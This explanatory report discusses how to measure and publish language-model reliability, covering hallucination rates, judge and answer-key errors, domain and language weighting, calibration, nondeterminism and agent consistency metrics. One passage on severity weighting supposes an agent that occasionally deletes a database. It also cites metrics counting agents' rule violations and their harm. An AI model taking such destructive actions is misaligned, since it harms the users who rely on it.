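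Whoever judges failures must also decide how to count requests that get no answer. When a provider's service returns an error, Artificial Analysis repeats the request up to 30 times. This is sensible for comparing models, but it keeps most outages out of the results, even though a customer whose request never got an answer would count that as a failure.

### Severity classes

Zhao suggests grading failures by severity so that an awkward phrase does not count as much as materially wrong advice. In an example with made-up numbers, a company accepts its billing service only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity 3 or higher is below 2.5% per conversation. These failures might include giving materially incorrect billing guidance, disclosing private account information, or telling a customer that an unresolved dispute is resolved, while clumsy wording would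 be rated below 3.

The alternative is to combine all failures into one weighted figure. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) weights an agent's violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, but leaves the result out of its overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. With those weights, four minor violations count as much as one serious one, so an agent that occasionally deletes a database could score as well as one that more often sorts a list wrongly. Reporting a separate rate for each class of failure avoids this but takes more testing, because the most serious failures are usually the rarest.

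### When the model declines to answer

A model that declines to answer misinforms no one, but it leaves the user without an answer. Declining may be the right result in a support service that can hand the case to a human, but it may be as bad as an error in a service that runs overnight with nobody watching.

Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues that sorted responses into correct, avoidant and incorrect. In the three model families they tested, the versions adapted to follow instructions were correct more often, avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. Whether such a model is more reliable depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

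The AA-Omniscience test measures this trade-off directly. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 short factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering. The model has no search engine or other tools and is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model judges each answer. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct, 28.0 is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted.

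The test's best-known figure is its "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator. The rate is the share of questions the model guessed wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly, so it is not an error rate over all questions. To get that error rate, a reader has to multiply by the share of questions that the model did not get right:

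incorrect / all questions = hallucination rate · (1 − accuracy)

Two of Anthropic's models show how much this matters. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. By September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% on the same test, and its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 73%, nearly three times Haiku's. Over all questions, however, Haiku was wrong 22% of the time and Fable 24%. Among only the answers that were clearly right or wrong, 58% of Haiku's and 26% of Fable's were wrong.

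In October 2026 Artificial Analysis updated its AA-Omniscience benchmark to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy, so most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The rest of a model's published figures can be calculated from two of them. The table shows two leading models at the start of November. "Max" and "high" are settings for how much effort the model puts into an answer.

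| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model at that point, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. Gemini was wrong far less often than Fable, mainly because it gave no full answer to more than a third of the questions.

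OpenAI's recent models have improved mostly by guessing less. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose only 4 points. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 for accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort was 59%. If its accuracy was close to Fable 5.1's 68%, it answered about 19% of all questions incorrectly.

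A low hallucination rate is meaningful only alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the older version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate and a net score of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

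The net score includes a judgement about severity, because one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Under that rule, answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer instead subtracted k times what a right answer adds, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k), which is 90% for k = 9. The ranking also depends on k. On the figures in the table, Fable 5.1 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon only if k is below about a half.

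A lawyer and a quiz writer would choose very different values of k, and the maker of a general model can't choose for them. A datasheet could instead report the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers over all requests, and let users apply their own weights. Those shares would still hold only for the instructions in the test and for similar questions. Without instructions to hold back, a model would probably guess more. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, so a model's error rate in ordinary use should be lower.

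### How judge errors distort a low failure rate

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but free text needs a person or another language model to judge it, and both make mistakes. According to Zhao, model judges can favour an answer for its position in a comparison, for its length, or because they wrote it. Human participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues overlooked some wrong answers, especially to difficult questions.

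A judge may miss a failure, or it may flag a correct output as one. If the true failure rate is p, then

measured rate = p · (share of failures caught) + (1 − p) · (share of correct outputs wrongly flagged)

Suppose the true failure rate p is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of correct outputs. Among 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 198 of the 9,900 correct outputs. The measured failure rate is then 288 in 10,000, or about 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. More than two thirds of the flagged outputs are correct.

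The same judge would be more accurate on a harder test. If the true failure rate were 20%, it would measure 19.6%, because the failures it missed would nearly cancel its false flags. A judge can therefore be good enough for a difficult benchmark and still be useless for measuring rare failures. The judge would also make reliable models look alike. A second model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the first model's, would get a measured rate of 2.4%, which is only about 15% lower than the first model's measured rate.

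An assessor who knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake can correct for them by solving the formula for p:

p = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) / (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

In the example, this is (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which recovers the true 1%. But suppose the assessor knows only that the judge wrongly flags between 1% and 3% of correct outputs, roughly the range one could infer if it had flagged 20 of 1,000 outputs that experts found correct. If the false-flag rate is 1%, the corrected failure rate is 2.1%. If it is 2.88%, the corrected failure rate is zero, because false flags alone would account for the whole measurement. The measured 2.88% is therefore consistent with any true failure rate from 0 to about 2%.

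Running more tests would reduce the sampling error in the 2.88%, but it would not narrow this range, because the doubt about the judge would remain. Uncertainty about the share of failures the judge catches affects the corrected rate much less. If that share could be anything from 80% to 100%, the corrected rate would range from 1.1% to 0.9%.

Experts could instead review everything the judge flagged. In the example, they would look at 288 outputs, clear 198 and confirm 90, which shows that at least 0.9% of the outputs were failures. The ten missed failures would be among the 9,712 outputs that the judge had passed, and experts who reviewed 1,000 of those would find about one. Experts therefore need to review far fewer outputs to establish a lower bound on the failure rate than to establish an upper bound, and users of a datasheet mostly need the upper bound.

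Another option is to use several judges, as Artificial Analysis does on one test of medical records, where it takes the majority verdict of three. If three judges like the one in the example made their mistakes independently, their majority would wrongly flag only 0.12% of correct outputs, and the measured rate would fall to 1.1%. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for programs written by separate teams, because models learn from much of the same text. Zhao warns that agreement between judges can't reveal a bias they share.

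Overall agreement with experts is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. The judge in the example gives the right verdict on 97.9% of outputs, but a judge that passed every output would be right on 99%. Jackson and colleagues chose one of Google's models as their judge because its verdicts matched human grading better than those of three other models. That is a reasonable way to choose a judge, but a datasheet would have to give the share of failures the judge catches and the share of correct outputs it wrongly flags, each measured against experts on the kind of output in question.

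Changing the judge can also change the results. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three of its tests, including AA-Omniscience, with a single newer model chosen for "strong agreement with human judgment". The same update corrected a banking test that had misgraded some agents that ran into a problem and then recovered. Most models' scores on the firm's overall index changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7 points. The index combines several tests, so the change on any one of them may have been larger. Zhao recommends giving the judge and the scoring rules version numbers separate from the model's, so that nobody mistakes a change in grading for a change in reliability.

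### Faulty answer keys

Even a perfect judge gives wrong verdicts if the answer key is wrong. Some questions have more than one right answer. One draft question for AA-Omniscience was which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, but many cases have. The revised question specifies the Privy Council case decided in 2020. Jackson and colleagues used an automated system to write and revise the questions, and people reviewed the results. Some errors evidently got through, since version 1.1 corrects questions that were ambiguous or wrong.

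Faulty keys most distort the results of models that make few errors. Suppose 2% of the keys in version 1.1 were wrong, and that models knew the true answers to those questions as often as to the others. Gemini 4 Carbon would be marked wrong on about 1.2% of all questions despite answering them correctly, which would be about a quarter of its recorded errors. Fable 5.1 would be wrongly marked down on about 1.4% of all questions, but these would be only about a sixteenth of its recorded errors. If a model were almost never wrong, nearly all of its recorded failures would come from faulty keys.

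The share of faulty tasks can be much higher than 2%. τ-bench tests agents on customer-service requests, and 24 of its 50 airline tasks contained errors. Rerunning the test on the clean tasks changed the results. In the worst case, every error would cause a correct solution to be marked wrong, and a perfect agent would have a measured failure rate of 48%. Repeating the runs on the faulty tasks would not have exposed the problem, because a faulty answer key produces the same grading error each time.

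Benchmark makers have started publishing cleaned versions. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, now has a refined version with 1,000, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixes instructions and test environments from the previous release. Rabanser and colleagues cite Vendrow and colleagues' (2025) work on cleaned benchmarks for the finding that popular benchmarks measure capability but not reliability. Cleaning also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions of AA-Omniscience are not directly comparable, so a model's failure rate on the old questions can't serve as a baseline for its successor's rate on the new ones.

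## Error rates by domain and by mix of use

A model's error rate on a test depends on which questions the test contains. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions. Its error rate was 9.1% on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, and 44.8% on RACE-H, which has multiple-choice questions at high-school level.

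To get the error rate a user should expect, an assessor weights these two rates by the user's operational profile, meaning how often each kind of request occurs. If 80% of the requests resemble BoolQ and 20% resemble RACE-H, the expected rate is

0.8 · 9.1% + 0.2 · 44.8% = 16.2%

With the shares reversed, the error rate is 37.7%. A datasheet that gave only the unweighted average of the two sets, 27%, would be off by more than ten percentage points for both users. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about equally well on both sets, so its error rate depends much less on the mix.

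| Model | Error on BoolQ | Error on RACE-H | Expected error, 80/20 mix | Expected error, 20/80 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 44.8% | 16.2% | 37.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.0% | 16.0% | 11.2% | 14.8% |

GPT-4o would be the better choice only for a user with more than 97% BoolQ-type requests.

The arithmetic is sound, but GPT-4o's 55.2% on RACE-H looks doubtful. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the same model, scored 82.0%. The paper's curves also show an overall success rate above 80% for GPT-4o, but the scores in its table give about 68% with the same weights. If GPT-4o's true score on RACE-H was around 85%, its expected error would vary only between about 10% and 14%.

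### How HIP-LLM combines domains

These figures come from a method called HIP-LLM, for hierarchical imprecise probability. The assessor first sorts tasks into domains and subdomains. In the experiment, the coding domain had two sets of programming problems, and the reasoning domain had BoolQ and RACE-H. The method treats domains as independent, so a failure in coding doesn't change the estimate for law. It treats subdomains within a domain as related, because they probably draw on the same abilities.

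The next step, partial pooling, deals with subdomains that have few test results. The method pulls each subdomain's result towards the average for its domain, and the pull is stronger where there is less data. If the domain average is μ and the pull counts as much as ν extra tests, then a subdomain with C correct answers out of N has

estimated success rate = (C + μ · ν) / (N + ν)

Suppose μ is 85% and ν is 50. A subdomain with 6 correct answers out of 10 gets an estimate of 81%, while one with 600 out of 1,000 gets 61%. In the full method, μ and ν are uncertain, and all the results in the domain help to estimate them. Pooling works well if the subdomains are alike. If one of them is an isolated weak spot with only ten test questions, pooling will mostly hide it.

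An assessor also has to state what they believed about μ and ν before the tests. Reasonable people will disagree about this, so HIP-LLM accepts ranges. For example, an assessor might say that the domain average is probably between 80% and 90%, and that this belief should count as much as 30 to 100 tests. The method tries many combinations within such ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. Putting those ranges into the simplified formula gives 75% to 87% for the subdomain with 10 tests, but 61% to 63% for the one with 1,000, because prior beliefs hardly matter with that much data.

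Finally, the method weights the subdomains to get a rate for each domain, and the domains to get a rate for the whole model. The weights can be fixed numbers or probability distributions. When exact frequencies can't be justified, Zhao suggests using a set of plausible profiles. If a user knows only that RACE-H-type tasks make up between 20% and 50% of requests, GPT-4o's expected error is between 16% and 27%. A user who knows nothing about the mix, except that every request is of a kind in the table, can still use the highest error rate in the table as an upper limit, because a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

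HIP-LLM's more elaborate statistics made little difference in a simulation where the true success rate was 58.6%. With 1,900 simulated tests and the correct profile, HIP-LLM gave a 90% interval of 54.5% to 61.0%, while a basic method with no pooling gave 54.9% to 60.6%. The results for larger samples are hard to interpret because two of HIP-LLM's reported medians lie below their own 90% intervals, which is impossible. In the GPT-4o example, by contrast, changing the profile moved the expected error by 21 points.

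Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no measured profile of use, so they weighted each benchmark by its number of questions. Reasoning counted for 85% of use only because its two benchmarks were larger. They say that such weights are not suitable for a real deployment.

### Zhao's argument and the component maker's answer

Zhao, who also worked on HIP-LLM, argued in November 2026 that reliability is a property of a model and its user together. Users send different requests, so they run into different flaws. They have different requirements, so an answer that satisfies one person may fail another. Even when two groups want the same thing, they may phrase it differently, and a model may handle one phrasing better. Zhao concluded that a reliability claim should name the users it covers, and should not be a permanent score for a model.

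Anthropic's usage data may offer some support. According to The Decoder, the company found that people get better results the longer they have used its Claude models. But this could also be because experienced users bring different tasks, or because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

Makers of electronic parts face the same problem, and they leave it to the user to convert a rate given at reference conditions. A model's maker could similarly publish an error rate p for each domain d, measured with stated settings, and leave each user to supply the share w of requests in that domain:

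expected error rate = Σ w(d) · p(d)

This would deal with Zhao's first point, since the maker wouldn't need to know anyone's profile. It could partly deal with the second if the table had separate columns for wrong answers, refusals and failures of different severity. The third point is harder to deal with, because each row would still hide differences in phrasing.

The formula also works only if p(d) is about the same for everyone who sends requests in domain d. Temperature meets this condition reasonably well for chips, since 70 °C is the same for every user. But one user's legal questions could be about parking fines and another's about cross-border mergers. If the model's error rates on those are 2% and 20%, a published rate of 8% for law would be wrong for both users.

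### How much error rates vary within a domain

Measurements suggest that error rates vary widely within a broad domain. *OmnilingualGAIA2*, a benchmark by Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) at Meta, tests agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. A datasheet could put all its tasks in a single row called "personal assistant". Yet of the benchmark's four types of task, models did best on searching for information and worst on tasks with ambiguous instructions. A single failure rate for the row would be too high for someone who mostly wants searches and too low for someone who often gives ambiguous instructions.

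Error rates can also vary within a narrower domain. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tested models on judging whether flaws in a medical study could have biased its results, a job with five parts. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model well behind the leading ones, answered detailed questions, and a set of rules turned its answers into verdicts. Those verdicts were right 58% of the time overall, but accuracy on individual parts ranged from 38% to 83%, with a margin of about 4 points either way, so chance can't explain the spread. When the model gave its verdicts directly, it was right only 37% of the time. A row labelled "assessing medical studies" would need to specify both the part of the job and the procedure.

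School subjects show the same pattern. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) ran six small open models on it and found that accuracy varied so much by subject that treating the questions as interchangeable would be misleading.

A table could also separate easy requests from hard ones. In *CodeEval* (2026), most of the stronger models had error rates below 15% on beginners' programming problems, while even the best exceeded 20% on advanced ones. (The paper's overall rate of 6.0% for GPT-4.1 must count errors differently, since no model's rate was below 8% at any level.) A company would find this split awkward to use, however, because it would have to grade its own requests on the test's scale before it could work out its profile.

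### Differences between languages

Language substantially affects error rates and is easier to identify than difficulty. Caciolai and colleagues translated their tasks into ten languages and tested seven models, some of which have since been replaced by newer versions. They counted a task as solved if any of three runs succeeded. Every model did worse outside English. The average gap was 8.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9.1 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 18.4, the largest, for a small Qwen model.

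Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of the gap to the models, 35% to defects in the translations and 10% to the automatic judge. If those shares apply to Gemini, its own failures account for only about 5 points of its 8.8-point gap.

The four types of task kept the same order of difficulty in every language, but the gap between languages was concentrated in tool use and final answers and was much smaller in calculation. A single conversion factor for each language, like the ones chip standards use for temperature, would therefore overstate the error rate on some tasks and understate it on others. It would require far fewer tests than measuring every combination of domain and language, because the maker would measure each domain only in English and publish one multiplier per language.

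The differences are larger for languages with little text available for training. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash had a translation quality score of 91.0 for widely used languages and 75.4 for a group of African and South American ones. The next-best model on the second group scored 43.7. These scores don't measure the share of translations that failed, but they show that a buyer who needs those languages can't choose a model based on its English results.

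The kind of failure can change as well. *BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models as agents in 23 languages, and all five succeeded less often in less-resourced languages such as Khmer and Tamil than in languages such as English and Chinese. In a sample of failed tasks, the Thai and Tamil ones more often involved mistakes in using tools or in the order of steps. An agent that makes such mistakes may book the wrong thing, which is usually worse than a clumsy answer. The translations were somewhat worse in the less-resourced languages here too, so the test may overstate the difference.

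### Stated confidence as a substitute for domains

A datasheet could sort answers by the model's stated confidence instead of sorting requests by subject. Whether this would help depends on the model's calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual success. As Rabanser and colleagues put it, answers given with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

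A model can have one without the other. Suppose a model gets 5% of answers wrong and says it is 95% confident every time. Its calibration is perfect, but the figure doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. A second model, also invented, has the same overall error rate but varies its confidence:

| Stated confidence | Share of answers | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 70% | 1% |
| 91% | 20% | 9% |
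| 75% | 10% | 25% |

This model is equally well calibrated and much more useful. A company could accept the answers in the top row, which have an error rate of 1%, and have people check the remaining 30%.

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the first model and 0.83 for the second. Rabanser and colleagues also use the Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The two models score 0.048 and 0.042. When errors are rare, a difference that matters a great deal to users barely changes the Brier score, so a datasheet should print the whole table.

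Confidence is more practical to use than domain because every answer comes with a confidence level, and nobody has to agree on the boundary between law and finance. A company could find its profile by counting the confidence levels in its own records. If its questions were harder than average, with only 40% of answers in the top row and 30% in each of the other two, its expected error rate would be 10.6%.

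This again assumes that each row applies equally to every user. Suppose half of the answers given with 91% confidence are about programming, of which 97% are right, and half are about law, of which 85% are right. The row as a whole is perfectly calibrated, but a law firm would see an error rate of 15% where the datasheet lists 9%. The maker would have to show that calibration holds within each domain, which again means testing each one. Leading models may also judge their own certainty poorly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 22% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly, although its instructions were to answer only if confident.

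### What detail costs

Every row in the table needs its own test questions. If a model gets 5% of 200 questions wrong, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 · √(0.05 · 0.95 / 200) = 3.0 percentage points

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Narrowing this to 1 point either way would take about 1,800 questions.

A table with 20 domains and 200 questions in each would need 4,000 questions. Together they would give the overall rate to within 0.7 points for someone who used all the domains equally, but most users don't. Someone with 80% of requests in one domain and 20% in another would have a margin of about 2.5 points, since the other 3,600 questions would cover domains they don't use. Testing 20 domains in 23 languages, with 200 questions for each domain in each language, would take 92,000 questions, all with checked translations and a judge that works in each language.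 *BabelArena* has 16,077 tasks, or about 54 for each domain in each language.

Dividing the table into narrower rows separates requests that fail at very different rates, but it also leaves fewer questions in each row, so the margins of error can be larger than the differences the table is supposed to show. Pooling data across neighbouring rows helps only to the extent that those rows are similar.

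### What people actually ask

The calculation also needs the user's profile, and published data show how much profiles differ. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) analysed 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. It compared these with OpenAI's figures for individual accounts worldwide.

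| Share of use | Australian WildChat | ChatGPT worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asking the model to produce something | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

If a model failed on 10% of requests to produce something and 2% of all others, its expected failure rate would be 8.0% with the Australian profile and 5.2% with the worldwide one. Ma and colleagues caution that the difference between the profiles reflects the two samples more than it reflects Australians. Persian accounts for 11.3% of the Australian conversations, and self-expression rose from under 10% in most of 2023 and 2024 to 60% in June 2025, so a few heavy users may have had a large effect. For a datasheet, though, any group of users is a similar sample with its own habits.

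Profiles also go out of date. Anthropic's last two usage reports used data from November 2025 and February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). According to PPC Land, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations between the two reports, partly because of school holidays, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%.

A company without its own records could start from OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which gives regularly updated shares of use by topic but excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its categories are very broad. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and sorted them with OpenAI's categories. They point out that "practical guidance" includes both questions about symptoms and questions about religious practice. A model's error rate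 on questions about symptoms is probably a poor guide to its error rate on questions about religious practice.

The larger problem is that common tests leave out much of what people do with language models. Writing and practical guidance make up 57% of ChatGPT messages in the worldwide figures, and none of the four benchmarks in the HIP-LLM experiment covers either. Even a benchmark on the right subject may contain the wrong kind of questions. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) compared climate benchmarks with real conversations and found that the benchmarks emphasise science and looking up facts, while users want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

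As Zhao points out, weighting can't replace observations that nobody made. Suppose a maker has measured an error rate of 5% on the 43% of use that its tests cover and has no results for the other 57%. The overall error rate could then be anything from 2% to 59%. A datasheet would need to list the kinds of request it doesn't cover, so that users could see how much of their profile has no measured error rate.

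A company that already uses a model can measure its error rate more directly by drawing 200 of its own past requests at random and having experts judge the answers. At an error rate of 5%, this gives the same margin of 3 percentage points as one row of the maker's table, but for the company's actual mix of subjects, languages and phrasings. The company doesn't need to define domains or estimate weights. The maker's table would be most useful earlier, for deciding which models to try.

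## Stability across repeated runs and changes of wording

A company that has experts judge a model's answers to 200 past requests will usually run each request only once. If it ran the same 200 again, some of the answers would differ, and the error rate probably would too. Customers add more variation by wording the same request differently. A single error rate averages over this variation, so two models with the same rate can behave very differently when someone repeats or rephrases a request.

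### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Most run-to-run variation comes from sampling, which services control with a setting called temperature. A higher temperature makes the model more likely to pick improbable continuations, and at temperature zero it always picks the most probable one. Repeated runs at temperature zero should in theory give the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

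In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He measured how much a model's responses vary when the same prompt is repeated. An open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens (the pieces of text a model writes one at a time). They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as Queens and 8 as New York City.

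Repeated runs of the same prompt can produce different text because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A language model adds a huge number of values for every token. When two continuations are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the later text depends on that choice.

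A user's answer can depend on how many requests the server is handling. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up each sum. A common explanation for the variation is that a chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order, but He points out that the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time, even on such a chip. No information passes between users, but nobody outside the company can predict or reproduce the load.

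In He's fix, the chip adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. The fix slows the model down. A test on a smaller model took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, though He had not put much effort into optimising it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for SGLang, another program for running models. In 50 trials, SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs for the same prompt, while its deterministic mode always produced one.

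This works only on a fixed set-up. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or type of processors can change the answers. The effect is greatest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, because an early rounding difference can change all the steps that follow.

A maker could therefore offer a service with no run-to-run variation, though it would be somewhat slower. There is no obvious reason it would fail less often. A prompt that used to get a wrong answer one time in ten would now get a wrong answer every time or never, so the fix turns random failures into systematic ones. Differences in text are also not necessarily differences in outcome. If the question is where Feynman was born, "Queens" and "New York City" are both correct.

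### pass^k and outcome consistency

The measures pass^k and pass@k describe how stable a model's successes are. If the model succeeds on a particular task with probability p, it succeeds in all of k separate runs with probability p^k, and pass^k is the average of p^k over all tasks. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the model succeeds on a task. For each task, this value equals the chance that two runs have the same outcome minus the chance that they have different ones. It is 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

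Two models that are both 90% accurate can differ in stability. A steady model fails the same 10% of tasks on every run, while an erratic one fails each task on 10% of runs.

| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass^5 | 90% | 59% |
| pass@5 | 90% | 99.999% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A company that produces the same 200 reports every night would prefer the steady model. After one night of careful checking, it would know which 20 reports to give to a person. With the erratic model, a different 20 or so would be wrong each night, and someone would have to check all 200.

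A programmer whose code has automatic tests would prefer the erratic model. If the code fails the tests, the programmer can ask again, and the chance that three attempts all fail is one in a thousand. The steady model would fail the same tenth of tasks however often the programmer asked.

For a service that answers each customer once and can't check the answers, the erratic and steady models have the same expected number of failures. But the erratic model may give different decisions to two customers in identical circumstances. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that approves a refund in three of five identical cases, which could damage the airline's reputation and create legal liability. The steady model may instead fail the same kind of customer every time.

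Some users want variation for its own sake. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note in *New Paper* that a creative writing assistant would be terrible if it always produced the same story.

### The Princeton study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton also tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, as agents on two benchmarks. They used the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. They also used the 26 τ-bench airline customer-service tasks that have no known errors.

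The study ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. It also tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, simulated tool faults, and changes to the format of data and tools. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100. The study calculates twelve metrics in four dimensions from these runs, all on a scale where 1 is best. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives each agent's scores, averaged over both benchmarks.

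| Dimension | Metric | What it compares or measures | Range over 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Success or failure across runs | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Action mix | Kinds of action taken across runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Action order | Sequence of actions across runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| | Resources | Cost, time and similar quantities across runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with and without tool faults | 0.81–1.00 |
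| | Environment | Accuracy with and without format changes | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | Accuracy with and without rewording | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence and actual success | 0.36–0.93 |
| | Discrimination | Confidence in successes and in failures | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | Both of the above, subtracted from 1 | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule broken | 0.67–0.99 |
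| | Harm | Severity when a rule is broken | 0.39–0.88 |

The agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but often took them in a different order. Their costs also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can attempt a task in more ways. Consistency also depended heavily on the kind of task. On Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the combined consistency score is 0.84 for τ-bench and 0.61 for GAIA.

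The paper describes five runs per task, but the scores on three of Princeton's τ-bench results pages fit three runs per task exactly. These pages are *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. For GPT-5.5, 62 successes in 78 runs give the published accuracy of 79.5%, and five tasks with mixed results give the published consistency of 0.829. The same calculation works for the other two models and gives a rough count of the tasks each model solved in every run.

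| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved in all three runs | Mixed results | Failed in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18 or 19 | 5 | 2 or 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12 or 13 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1 to 3 | 7 | 16 to 18 |

The consistency scores are close together, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 is a single task. Yet GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 tasks every time, while Claude 3 Haiku solved at most 3. Haiku's consistency comes mainly from failing tasks every time. Pass^3 is about 70% for GPT-5.5, just under 50% for GPT-5.2 and no more than 12% for Haiku.

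The counts also show how much retrying helps, which a user would probably find more useful than a consistency score. When GPT-5.5 failed, another run of the same task succeeded about 31% of the time, compared with 11% for Haiku. These are rough estimates because there were only 26 tasks.

Few runs also make a model look more consistent than it is. If an agent succeeded half the time on every task, its true consistency would be 0, but some tasks would have the same outcome in every run by luck. The expected score would be 0.33 with three runs and 0.20 with five. Princeton says that the score is meant to describe the runs it observed. A datasheet is about future runs, so it would have to correct for this. If s is the score from K runs, the corrected score is

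(K · s − 1) / (K − 1)

which lowers GPT-5.5's 0.829 to 0.74.

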